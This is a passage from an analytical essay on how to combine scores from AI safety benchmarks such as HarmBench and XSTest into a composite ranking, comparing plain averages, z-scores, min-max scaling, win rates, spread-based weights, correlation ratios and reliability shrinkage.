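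A stronger reason to think the estimates are too low is that all six models answered the same prompts. An unusually hard sample of prompts lowers every model's score, so much of that error cancels out in the differences between models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models this way. On many tests, the error variance of the difference between two models' scores was about equal to that of a single model's score, or half what it would be if the errors were independent. If the same held here, the estimated reliability of XSTest would rise from 0.62 to 0.81, and that of SimpleSafetyTests without Grok-4 from 0.31 to 0.66.

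Rounding to two decimals has the opposite effect and would lower the XSTest estimate to about 0.57. A larger problem is that the observed variance comes from only six models. If the models' scores were normally distributed, a 95% interval for XSTest's reliability would run from about 0 to 0.94. With so few models, an evaluator who planned to shrink each test's scores in proportion to its reliability would have very little information about how much to shrink them.

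### Repeated runs and judges

Part of the error arises because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Wang calls this "prediction noise" and uses "data noise" for the error that comes from the choice of questions. For pairs of models that answered the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On the MATH-500 mathematics test, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise.

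An evaluator can reduce prediction noise by averaging several runs of the test. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance of the score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. These proportions would differ on a saturated test, where most questions are easy for every model.

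Repeated runs don't reduce data noise. Wang allows that data noise doesn't matter when people care only about one fixed set of questions, as in a driving test with published questions. But the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests stand for a far larger number of dangerous requests that people might make, so the error from choosing these 100 still matters.

Judge models add another source of error. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, measured this error by sampling 200 answers per task and having GPT-4o mini rate them ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. This was narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones but similar to the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking, and *MÖVE* recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers. Judging whether a model refused a request may be easier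 than judging the qualities scored in *MÖVE*, such as factual correctness. However, all six models' XSTest scores lie within a range of 0.04, so judge error as large as that in *MÖVE* would matter.

Repeating the ratings measures a judge's consistency but not its accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that a reliability coefficient calculated from one fixed judge's verdicts can't describe the judge at all. The verdicts vary by response and by marking criterion, but they all come from the same judge, so they don't show what another judge would have decided. The estimates in the table have the same weakness. If a judge regularly mistakes one model's polite refusals for compliance, the formula treats the resulting gap as a real difference in safety. HELM Safety uses two judges, so it would be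 possible to estimate how often they disagree, but not from the published averages.

Some tests also have a limit on how reliable they can become. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that when a question has several legitimate answers and the test accepts only one, even a perfectly repeated procedure leaves some uncertainty. It warns that leaderboards mislead when they combine such tasks with tasks that have one checkable answer, because strong results on the checkable tasks can hide noisy rankings on the rest. Requests on the border between safe and dangerous probably also have several legitimate answers, since reasonable people disagree about where a model should refuse. Standardising the scores gives a test of this kind as much variance in the composite as one with clear answers.

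### Min-max scaling and win rates

Other ways of putting tests on a common scale have the same effect. Min-max scaling gives the lowest score in the cohort a 0 and the highest a 1, and places the others in proportion:

- scaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

With min-max scaling, a raw point is worth the test's weight w divided by the range of scores, instead of w divided by the standard deviation. For the six HELM models, the range is 0.58 on HarmBench and 0.04 on XSTest, so if the tests have equal weights, a point on XSTest counts 14.5 times as much as a point on HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 0.71. If one model scores lower than the others and the others are tied, it gets 0 and they get 1, however small the gap.

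Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses min-max scaling in a composite of capability tests. The models it compares scored between 72.0 and 98.2 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with four tied at the top. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, they scored between 6.7 and 86.7. A point on HumanEval therefore counts about three times as much as a point on AIME, although the two tests have equal declared weights.

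Min-max scaling is very sensitive to outliers because the range depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring models. If a model with GLM 5.1's XSTest score of 0.46 joined the six from November, the range would grow from 0.04 to 0.53, and Gemini's scaled lead over Claude would shrink from 0.75 to 0.06.

An evaluator can also ignore the size of the gaps between scores and use only their order. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against all opponents across all tests. With five opponents and five tests, each HELM model has 25 comparisons. GPT-5 wins 18, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wins 16 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wins 15. Gemini beats all five opponents on XSTest and on AnthropicRedTeam, where all six models score within 0.04 of each other, and each of those ten wins counts as much as a win on HarmBench.

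The value of a small lead then depends on how many models it overtakes. Scores on a saturated test are close together, so passing one more prompt can move a model ahead of several others. In the cohort of ten where one model fails one prompt in 10,000, that model loses to all nine others, as it would if it had failed every prompt.

### Rankings that depend on other models

With a plain average, the order of two models depends only on their own scores. Z-scores and win rates are relative to the cohort, so the order can also depend on which other models are included.

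When z-scores are calculated across all six models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's total is 0.02 higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Removing fifth-placed DeepSeek R1 and recalculating puts Gemini ahead by 0.88, while removing Grok-4 instead puts Claude ahead by 1.77, even though Claude's and Gemini's test results stay the same. DeepSeek R1 has the lowest XSTest score, so removing it narrows the spread on that test and gives Gemini's lead there more weight. Removing Grok-4 narrows the spread on SimpleSafetyTests, which more than doubles the weight of Claude's 0.03 lead on that test.

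Win rates have a similar problem. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat tests as voters and models as candidates, and trace the problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem from voting theory. The theorem shows that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Win rates fail the condition that the order of two models should not depend on a third.

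Their example has nine tests and three models. The first two models win ten comparisons each, so they tie. A fourth model then joins, without changing how the first three rank against one another on any test. The second model beats the newcomer on all nine tests and the first model beats it on six, so the second model now leads by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17 for the first model, which seems to be a slip and doesn't affect the order.)

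Zhang and Hardt then measured how much such changes could reorder real leaderboards. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models whose addition would most change the order of that top fifth. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model could move by at least half the length of the list. Benchmarks whose tests ranked the models more differently tended to be less stable, though missing results may have distorted that comparison.

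They also studied seven benchmarks that use plain averages. Adding weaker models to these benchmarks cannot change the order of the existing ones, so they replaced some of the correct answers on each test with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on the test but should leave their order unchanged, much as saturation can. With at least 10% of every test's answers left intact, the change could move some model by 18% to 71% of the table, depending on the benchmark. A plain average is therefore stable when models join or leave, but not when the spreads of the tests change.

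These figures describe the most disruptive changes a search could find, so they don't show how much rankings usually move. Zhang and Hardt also left out win-rate benchmarks on which the models' scores hardly differed, because ties complicate the calculation. The study supports the general point about relative scores, but it didn't measure the effect of saturated tests.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that Arrow's theorem covers every conceivable pattern of rankings, whereas real benchmarks may show only some of them. They studied MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and treated measures of accuracy and efficiency as the voters. When they averaged the ranks, adding one model to a group of 15 reversed the order of an existing pair in 44 subjects. But if the rankings have enough structure, majority voting between pairs of models gives a consistent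 order, and the order of each pair doesn't depend on the other models. For example, this works if the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. The rankings had this structure for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined.

Their result resolves the objection about stability but not the problem of noise. In a majority vote between two models, a test counts as a full vote even if one model leads by a single prompt.

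Discarding the size of the gaps can also make a leaderboard harder to rig. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put it at the top of a leaderboard. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under win rates and 13 under the plain average. With a plain average, a very large gain on a few tests can outweigh mediocre results on the rest, but under win rates a model gains nothing more on a test once it ranks first.

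The calculation treats every test as requiring the same effort, however much the model's score has to rise. On a saturated test, a model may need to improve on only a few prompts to reach first place, so a developer could probably get it there with much less effort than on a test with widely spread scores.

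## The view that a test which no longer separates models should count for less

If the remaining differences on a saturated test are mostly noise, an evaluator can reasonably conclude that the test should have little influence on the ranking. On this view, the test's low effective weight in a plain average is correct. Some weighting methods go further and cut the nominal weight of any test on which the models score alike.

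### The case for a lower weight

People use a ranking to choose between models. If every model in the cohort refuses the same dangerous requests, those requests give a buyer no reason to prefer one model over another, however much refusal matters. Seat belts are vital too, but a buyer choosing among cars that all have them will decide on other grounds. When the options are already known, *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for British civil servants, similarly suggests finding criteria by asking how the options differ "in ways that matter".

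Decision analysts apply the same idea to weights, through a method called swing weighting. According to *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases*, a British government guide, it takes account of both the importance of a criterion and the size of the gap between the best and worst options. The analyst typically rescales each criterion so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1, then judges how much the whole gap is worth. If a point is worth the same on every test, a test with range R gets a weight proportional to R, and a model's score contributes in proportion to:

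- R × (score − lowest score) / R = score − lowest score

The range cancels out, so the ranking is the same as under a plain average. Swing weighting therefore supports a plain average only if a point matters equally on every test. An evaluator who thinks the last 0.03 on a test of weapons requests matters more than 0.03 on other tests can give that test a larger weight.

Akhtar and colleagues note that if a benchmark is valid, saturation means the task can be considered "solved". Giving the test less weight then shifts attention to problems that models haven't solved. But Akhtar and colleagues also warn that scores can converge because a test is too coarse, which may hide differences in robustness. For example, perfect scores on HarmBench's direct requests wouldn't show that models refuse reliably when someone tries to jailbreak them.

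A plain average also keeps the weight of a saturated test fixed. The test has no effect on the ranking while every model passes, but as soon as one fails, that model's composite score drops without anyone having to notice the failure and revise the weights.

Publishing a plain average doesn't commit its makers to this view. When HELM Safety showed signs of saturation, Kaiyom and colleagues called for harder tests rather than less weight for the easy ones. The explicit argument comes mainly from multi-criteria decision analysis, the study of choices with several objectives. *Evaluation of the importance of criteria for the selection of cryptocurrencies* (2021) treats a criterion that carries more information as more important to the decision. *Iterative Random Weight EC-TOPSIS Method for Ranking Companies on Social Media* (2025) adds that CRITIC, a method based on this idea, keeps out subjective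 factors. That could appeal to evaluators who can't agree whether biased answers matter more than dangerous ones.

### Three ways to turn spread into weight

Suppose four models take three tests, and a higher score on each test means a safer model. The refusal test has 100 prompts and is saturated.

| Model | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
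| C | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

**Standard-deviation weights.** The simplest method, as *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* (2024) explains, divides each criterion's standard deviation σ by the sum of all the standard deviations:

- weight of test j = σⱼ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃)

The standard deviations are 0.0071 for refusal, 0.2236 for jailbreak resistance and 0.1118 for honesty. The refusal test's weight is its standard deviation divided by the sum of all three, 0.0071 / 0.3425, or 2.1%.

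Applying standard-deviation weights to the original scores counts spread twice, once in the weights and once in the scores. The refusal test's effective weight falls from 2.0% with equal nominal weights to 0.08% with standard-deviation weights.

**Entropy weights.** Entropy here measures how evenly the models share the total score on a test. With m models, the calculation has four steps:

- p = a model's score / the sum of all models' scores on the test
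- E = −(sum of p × ln p over the models) / ln m
- d = 1 − E
- weight of a test = its d / the sum of d over all tests

If all models score the same, E is 1 and the test gets no weight. In the example, d is 0.00002 for refusal, 0.0522 for jailbreak resistance and 0.0108 for honesty, so the refusal test gets 0.03% of the weight. *Sensitivity Assessment of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods in Chemical Engineering Optimization Applications* (2024) credits the procedure to Hwang and Yoon (1981) and cites a review that found it was often described as the most popular weighting technique in the field.

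However, entropy weights depend on whether the evaluator records successes or failures. Restated as failure rates, the refusal scores are 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. These scores vary widely relative to their mean, and restating all three tests this way raises the refusal test's weight from 0.03% to 60%. Safety tests report results in both directions, so an arbitrary choice of format could decide whether a saturated test counts for almost nothing or for more than the other tests combined. Standard-deviation weights don't have this problem, because reversing a scale doesn't change the standard deviation of the scores.

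**CRITIC weights.** The name stands for Criteria Importance Through Intercriteria Correlation. The method favours tests whose scores vary and don't duplicate the results of other tests. It uses the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together:

- Cⱼ = σⱼ × the sum of (1 − r) over every other test
- weight of test j = Cⱼ / the sum of C over all tests

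The refusal test has a correlation of 0.95 with jailbreak resistance and −0.32 with honesty, and jailbreak resistance and honesty are uncorrelated. Subtracting each of the refusal test's correlations from 1 gives 0.05 and 1.32, so its C is 0.0071 × (0.05 + 1.32), or 0.0097. The other two tests have C values of 0.2351 and 0.2590, so the refusal test's weight is 1.9% of the total.

This calculation leaves out min-max scaling, which is part of the usual CRITIC procedure. *Selected multi-criteria decision-making methods and their applications to product and system design* (2024) starts with this step and notes that the weights depend on how the analyst rescales the scores. Min-max scaling turns the refusal scores into 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are almost as spread out as the scaled scores on the other two tests.

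| Method | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.1% | 65.3% | 32.6% |
| Entropy, success rates | 0.03% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Entropy, failure rates | 60.5% | 30.4% | 9.2% |
| CRITIC, original scores | 1.9% | 46.7% | 51.4% |
| CRITIC, min-max scores | 27.8% | 22.5% | 49.7% |

With min-max scaling, the saturated refusal test gets more weight than the jailbreak test. If the evaluator also applies the weights to the scaled scores, a point on the refusal test counts as much as 37 points on the jailbreak test. CRITIC in its usual form therefore doesn't reliably discount a saturated test. To make it do so, an evaluator has to skip the scaling, which is possible only if the tests already share a scale.

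Even without scaling, a saturated test can change the ranking through its correlations with other tests. CRITIC lowers the jailbreak test's weight because jailbreak scores correlate with scores on the refusal test, where the best and worst models are only two prompts apart. As a result, model B ranks just ahead of model A. Although the refusal test has a weight of only 1.9%, removing it raises the jailbreak test's weight from 47% to 67% and moves A ahead of B.

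### The Benchmark Health Index

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses both standard-deviation and CRITIC weights to rate AI benchmarks. Its criteria are signs of benchmark quality, so none of its weights represents the importance of a kind of safety. The first version covered 106 benchmarks, with results from the technical reports of 91 models, and a later one covers 158 benchmarks and 117 models.

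The index has three parts: how well a benchmark separates models, how much room it leaves for higher scores, and how widely developers use it. Only the first part uses standard-deviation weights, which combine two indicators. One is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the benchmark's observed range. The other is the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores. Zhu and colleagues put both on a min-max scale and give more weight to the indicator that varies more across benchmarks.

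The first indicator doesn't work well on saturated tests, because its threshold shrinks with the range of scores. On the hypothetical refusal test, 2% of the range is 0.0004, so a difference of one prompt in 100 is enough to count two models as distinct. In the first version, the programming test HumanEval scored the maximum of 1.00 on this indicator, even though Zhu and colleagues describe its score gaps as too narrow to distinguish models effectively. HumanEval's low values on the second indicator and on room for higher scores partly correct for this.

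CRITIC then combines the three parts of the index, with nearly equal weights of 32.6%, 35.7% and 31.6% in the later version. Zhu and colleagues tested the ranking's stability by adding random noise to the scores. At the highest noise level, the new rankings had a correlation with the original rankings of 0.858 under CRITIC and 0.843 under equal weights. When they instead removed 60% of the models, the correlation was slightly higher under equal weights, at 0.930 against 0.926. Since min-max scaling gives all three parts a similar spread, these results don't show how CRITIC would perform in a composite where one criterion had lost nearly all of its spread.

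Zhu and colleagues would demote saturated benchmarks to "basic sanity checks", so evaluators would still run them.

### Spread is not importance

A test's importance depends on a judgement about harm, which can't be derived from how widely the tested models' scores vary. Suppose every model refuses requests for nerve-agent instructions, but the models differ widely in how often they apologise needlessly. Weights based on spread would then go almost entirely to the apology test. A plain average would rank the models in much the same way, but a point lost on the nerve-agent test would still lower the composite score as much as a point lost on the apology test. The objection therefore applies mainly to methods that treat spread as a measure of importance.

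Defenders can reply that weights need not come only from spread. Wolny (2025), in *Comparison of Key Weighting Methods in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, distinguishes between subjective methods, which ask people what matters, objective methods, which use the data, and hybrids of the two. But if a hybrid multiplies a judged weight by one based on spread, a test with no spread still gets a weight of zero, however important people think it is. Averaging the two sets of weights would preserve half of the judged weight. In the example, the refusal test would get about 18%, halfway between an equal third and its standard-deviation weight of 2.1%.

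### When a new model joins

Weights based on spread also change when the set of models changes. Under standard-deviation weights, model A leads model B by 0.065. Suppose a fifth model joins with scores of 0.99 on refusal, 0.60 on jailbreak resistance and 0.05 on honesty. The spread on honesty grows, that test's weight rises from 33% to 56%, and B now leads A by 0.026, although neither model's results have changed. A developer could exploit this by submitting a weak model to increase the weight of a test that suits its main product. A plain average avoids this problem because its weights are fixed.

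An evaluator could avoid the problem by calculating the weights once from a reference cohort and keeping them fixed. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) similarly distinguishes a "global scale", whose limits analysts set independently of the options, from a "local scale", whose limits are set by the options themselves.

But if a test was saturated when the evaluator fixed the weights, a later model can fail it while barely lowering its composite score. Standard-deviation weights based on the six HELM models of November 2025 would have been 74% for HarmBench and 4% for XSTest. With those weights fixed, GLM 5.1's low XSTest score in May 2026 would have lowered its composite score by 0.02, compared with 0.096 in a plain average and nothing if the evaluator had dropped the test.

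Recalculating the weights would restore the penalty. If the fifth hypothetical model instead scored 0.50 on refusal and matched the average of the other four on the remaining tests, the refusal test's weight would rise from 2.1% to 40%. An evaluator who bases weights on spread must therefore either recalculate them, which makes the ranking depend on which models are included, or keep them fixed, which leaves only a very small penalty for new failures on old tests. A plain average avoids both problems, which is the strongest reason to prefer it to other methods that let a saturated test count for less.

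### When the spread is noise

These methods also depend on spread being informative, but part of it may be measurement error. Suppose that all models have the same true pass rate of 90% on two tests, one with 25 prompts and the other with 2,500. By chance alone, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.06 on the short test and 0.006 on the long one. Standard-deviation weights would give the short test about ten times as much weight, even though the models' true pass rates are the same on both tests.

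A plain average also includes this noise, but it doesn't give the noisier test a larger nominal weight. The same applies to marking errors. If formatting errors caused much of the jump in BBQ's spread in May 2026, standard-deviation weights would have increased BBQ's weight when its scores became less trustworthy.

An evaluator could try to subtract the error variance before calculating the weights, but with only a few models the result would be very uncertain.

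### Keeping the old test as a regression check

Removing a saturated test saves money and leaves room for a harder one. To catch later failures, supporters of this view usually suggest running the old test outside the composite as a regression check, which shows whether new models still pass what earlier ones passed. SimpleSafetyTests has only 100 prompts, so running it on each new model would cost little. A large drop, like GLM 5.1's on XSTest, would be obvious even with 100 prompts, but a drop of one or two points could be chance.

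A regression check needs a rule for what happens when a model fails. Otherwise, a reader who sees only the composite would not learn of the failure. The evaluator could return the test to the composite, publish a warning beside the score, or treat the test as a pass-or-fail minimum. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators set out procedures for revising and retiring a test when they design it. That would also be a good time to decide what a later failure should mean. An evaluator who leaves a dormant weight in a plain average needs no such rule, but readers could miss a failure that lowers the average only slightly.

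The case for removal is weakest for dangerous-capability tests that no model can yet pass, since their high reversed scores don't mean the problem is solved. If an evaluator retires such a test, the first model to gain the ability will get the same composite score as it would have without the ability.

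## The view that every criterion should keep its declared influence

Many readers take a published weight of 20% to mean that the test has a fifth of the influence on the composite score. In the November 2025 HELM Safety results, XSTest had that nominal weight but supplied about 0.5% of the composite's variance. Some statisticians object that such a composite misinforms its readers. On this view, its makers should adjust it until each criterion has its declared influence, even if the scores on that criterion have bunched together.

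### The case from country and university rankings

The argument comes from research on composite indicators, which rank countries, universities and similar bodies. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2005) write in *Tools for Composite Indicators Building*, a European Commission manual, that weights "commonly represent the relative importance of each indicator". Some developers set the weights by asking experts to divide 100 tokens among the criteria, with more going to the more important ones. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) point out in *Ratings and rankings* that experts and readers both treat these weights as measures of importance, but that weights don't work that way in a weighted average.

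Their example is a university dean who scores her staff on research, teaching and administration, with equal weights. Suppose the three scores are uncorrelated and research has seven times the variance of each of the others. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.78 for research and 0.11 for each of the others. Standardising the scores removes this imbalance but can leave another. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, their squared correlations with the total are each 0.66, against 0.23 for research. A researcher could fairly complain that the equal weights favour teaching.

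To measure such mismatches, Paruolo and colleagues use the correlation ratio, which is the share of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if one criterion were held fixed. The calculation has three steps:

- Plot the composite score against the score on the criterion.
- Fit a curve that gives the average composite score at each value of the criterion.
- Divide the variance of the fitted values by the variance of the composite.

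If the curve is a straight line, the correlation ratio equals the squared correlation. Unlike effective weights, correlation ratios don't add up to 100% when criteria are correlated, because correlated criteria can each account for the same variance. Paruolo and colleagues prefer the ratio partly because it can't be negative, as an effective weight can be when a criterion is negatively correlated with the rest of the composite.

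They applied it to six published indices. For each index, they divided every criterion's nominal weight and correlation ratio by those of the most heavily weighted criterion, then took the largest difference between the two results. A value of 0 would mean influence matched the declared weights exactly.

| Index | Largest mismatch |
|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2010 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | 0.34 |
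| Academic Ranking of World Universities | 0.36 |
| Times Higher Education Supplement university ranking | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | 0.63 |
| Sustainable Society Index | 0.91 |

In the Times Higher Education ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% but only 9% of the summed correlation ratios. Employers' opinions had a weight of 10% but a share of 24%. The 2009 Human Development Index gave its four indicators weights from 11% to 33%, but their correlation ratios were all between 0.78 and 0.84. The indicators were so strongly correlated that they ranked countries in roughly the same way, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index gave two groups of indicators the same weight, but their correlation ratios were 0.64 and 0.06.

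### When no positive weights will do

The obvious remedy is to calculate the weights that would give each criterion the influence the makers want. Paruolo and colleagues show that, when the relationships are linear, exactly one set of weights gives the desired ratios between the squared correlations. If that set contains a negative weight, no set of non-negative weights can produce the declared influence.

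They tried this on five of the six indices, leaving out the 2010 Human Development Index, which multiplies its components instead of adding them. Four of the five needed at least one negative weight, which no index maker could sensibly publish because it would lower a country's score for doing well. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a usable solution, in which the two groups that were supposed to count equally would need weights of 0.16 and 0.41.

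Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, developed three tools for adjusting the weights in a composite score. The first fits a flexible curve to estimate each criterion's correlation ratio and gives a margin of error. The second splits the ratio into a part due to the criterion itself and a part due to its correlation with other criteria. If most of the ratio is due to correlation, changing the criterion's weight will have little effect. The third searches numerically for the weights that bring each criterion's influence closest to its target.

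Becker and colleagues tested the search on the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. The index's makers wanted one of its four components, reporting practices, to count twice as much as each of the others. The search produced weights of 0.12, 1.30, −0.46 and 0.05, with 1.30 for reporting practices. When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting practices, the components' influence still missed its targets, and South Africa would have dropped 31 places.

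The search worked much better on an index of how well European landscapes retain water. Its five indicators are only weakly correlated, and positive weights between 0.10 and 0.29 gave each of them exactly a fifth of the influence. Becker and colleagues treat such weights as a way to learn which weights matter and which criteria are redundant, and don't recommend applying them blindly.

### How the two measures treat a saturated test

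To restore a test's declared influence, an evaluator must choose a measure of influence, and the choice matters a great deal for saturated tests. The table applies both measures to the six models in the November 2025 HELM Safety results, using squared correlations instead of fitted curves because there are so few models.

| Test | Nominal weight | Effective weight | Correlation ratio | Share of summed ratios |
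|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 20% | 82% | 0.99 | 40% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20% | 9% | 0.67 | 27% |
| BBQ | 20% | 5% | 0.35 | 14% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 20% | 4% | 0.49 | 19% |
| XSTest | 20% | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.4% |

SimpleSafetyTests has a declared influence of one fifth. Its effective weight is less than half of that. Its influence is more than a fifth when measured by the correlation ratio, because the models that do well on it also do well on HarmBench, which largely determines the composite. Someone building the composite who used the correlation ratio would therefore lower the weight of SimpleSafetyTests.

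The correlation ratio can also fail to reveal saturation, because correlations don't depend on scale. Suppose the six models' scores on SimpleSafetyTests kept the same pattern but were ten times closer together. The test's effective weight would fall from 8.7% to 0.9%, while its correlation ratio would only fall from 0.67 to 0.61. The ratio measures how well a test's scores predict the composite, not how much they contribute to it.

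Solving for equal correlation ratios on the six models gives an absurd result: AnthropicRedTeam would need a weight of −1.9 and XSTest 2.1, and GPT-5, which has the highest plain average, would come last. Each test would then correlate equally with the composite, but only at 0.04. Six models are far too few for this calculation, and rounding alone could change the weights drastically. Nguyen (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, tested a similar search on simulated data with four criteria and found that the weights stabilized only with about 400 observations.

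### What SimpleSafetyTests would need

With effective weights as the measure, positive weights can deliver any declared shares, as long as no positive combination of the tests gives every model the same total. Let b₁, b₂ and so on be the desired shares. The weights that minimise the following quantity have the right proportions:

- ½ Var(C) − (b₁ ln w₁ + b₂ ln w₂ + …)

At the minimum, each test's contribution w × Cov(x, C) equals its b. The logarithms keep every weight above zero, and the weights can then be rescaled to add up to 1. Investors use the same calculation to spread a portfolio's risk evenly across its assets.

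Suppose an evaluator raises only the nominal weight of SimpleSafetyTests and divides the remaining weight equally among the other four tests. SimpleSafetyTests accounts for a fifth of the composite score's variance when its weight reaches 38%. One point on it then counts as much as 2.5 points on HarmBench, so failing one of its 100 prompts lowers the composite score as much as failing about eight of HarmBench's 321.

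That increase is fairly small because SimpleSafetyTests overlaps with HarmBench. If the tests were uncorrelated, SimpleSafetyTests would need a weight of 49%. XSTest, which has almost no overlap with HarmBench, would need 72%.

Raising one test to a fifth doesn't bring the others into line. With SimpleSafetyTests at 38%, HarmBench still supplies 72% of the variance and XSTest only 0.3%. For all five tests to supply a fifth each, the weights would have to change much more:

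| Test | Nominal weight needed | Value of one point, in HarmBench points |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 1.3% | 1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 12.9% | 9.7 |
| BBQ | 22.5% | 17 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 18.1% | 14 |
| XSTest | 45.1% | 34 |

With these weights, a model that complied with every harmful request in HarmBench would lose only 0.013 from its composite score. It could make up for that with a lead of 0.03 on XSTest, or about 13 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.65 on HarmBench, would move into first place, just ahead of GPT-5, which scored 0.98.

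### Restoring influence to error

The main objection is that the adjustment gives influence to differences that may be error, since neither effective weights nor correlation ratios separate error from real differences. Prompt counts suggest that about two fifths of the variance on XSTest is error, and the equal-influence composite gives that test 45% of the weight. The top three models in that composite, Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are within 0.003 of one another, which is less than the standard error of the gap between two of them, about 0.005. In the plain average, GPT-5 leads Gemini by 0.068, well beyond the likely error.

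Supporters can answer that the makers chose the test and declared its weight, so they should improve the test or publish a different weight. A plain average reduces the test's influence without any disclosure. But that answer supports disclosure more than reweighting. A reader who wanted a fifth of the ranking to depend on appropriate refusals wouldn't be satisfied if much of that fifth depended on which 450 prompts the test happened to include.

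Evaluators can instead standardise the scores and limit how much this magnifies error. They can shrink less reliable scores more, set a minimum for the standard deviation they divide by, or take the standard deviation from an earlier cohort.

### Shrinking scores by their reliability

If a test is noisy, a model with an unusually high score has probably been lucky as well as good. Truman Kelley, an American psychologist and statistician, proposed a correction for this in the 1920s. It pulls each score towards the cohort's mean by an amount that depends on the test's reliability r:

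- estimated true score = r × score + (1 − r) × mean

XSTest has an estimated reliability of 0.62 and a mean of 0.968 across the six models. Gemini's score of 0.99 becomes 0.62 × 0.99 + 0.38 × 0.968, or 0.982. Claude's score of 0.96 becomes 0.963, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.030 to 0.019.

The evaluator has to standardise the shrunken scores with the original standard deviation, or calculate ordinary z-scores first and multiply them by r. Using the shrunken scores' own standard deviation would cancel the correction, because shrinking reduces the standard deviation and the gaps between scores by the same factor.

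Multiplying by r gives the z-scores a standard deviation of r and a variance of r². Consider a composite of five uncorrelated tests with equal weights, four of which are perfectly reliable. The fifth has an effective weight of r² / (4 + r²):

| Reliability of the fifth test | Example | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | No measurement error | 20% |
| 0.76 | SimpleSafetyTests, six models | 12.6% |
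| 0.62 | XSTest, six models | 8.8% |
| 0.31 | SimpleSafetyTests without Grok-4 | 2.3% |
| 0.13 | XSTest if failure rates fell to a tenth | 0.4% |
| 0 | Nothing but error | 0% |

As a test saturates and its reliability approaches zero, shrinkage returns it to the low effective weight it would have in a plain average. The makers could restore the declared fifth by multiplying the test's nominal weight by 1/r, but that would undo the shrinkage.

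Shrinking the z-scores increases Claude's lead over Gemini in total score from 0.02 to about 0.7, if the two largest tests, BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam, count as perfectly reliable. This result is closer to that of the plain average, where Claude also has a clear lead.

Pulling scores towards the mean raises the scores of the worst models, which could seem dangerous on a safety test. For example, Grok-4's score on SimpleSafetyTests rises from 0.92 to 0.934. But a very large failure increases the observed variance and with it the test's estimated reliability, so scores are shrunk less. When GLM 5.1 scored 0.46 on XSTest in May 2026, the test's estimated reliability was above 0.99, so shrinkage would have hardly changed that score.

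The weak point is the estimate of r, which is very uncertain with only six models. In the five-test example, the interval for XSTest's r runs from about 0 to 0.94, so the test's effective weight could be anywhere between 0% and 18%.

### A lower limit on the divisor

The second method needs no estimate of reliability. The evaluator chooses a smallest allowed standard deviation, L, and divides by whichever is larger:

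- z = (score − mean) / max(SD, L)

In the earlier example, nine of ten models pass all 10,000 prompts and the tenth gets −3 for a single failure. The tenth model's raw score is 0.00009 below the mean, so with a limit of 0.01 its standardised score is −0.009, and the failure has almost no effect. If the tenth model failed half of the prompts, the standard deviation would be 0.15, well above the limit, and the model would again get −3.

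A limit that only prevents division by zero is too small to help. In the example with one failure, the standard deviation is 0.00003, so a limit of 0.000001 would leave the score at −3. The limit has to be large enough to change the score, such as the smallest score difference the evaluator would care about.

With a limit of zero, the composite uses ordinary z-scores. If the limit is larger than the standard deviation of every test, all the scores have the same divisor and the models rank as they would in a plain average. For the six HELM models, a limit of 0.05 is larger than the standard deviation of every test except HarmBench. A point would then count the same on each of the four saturated tests, and as much as 4.3 points on HarmBench.

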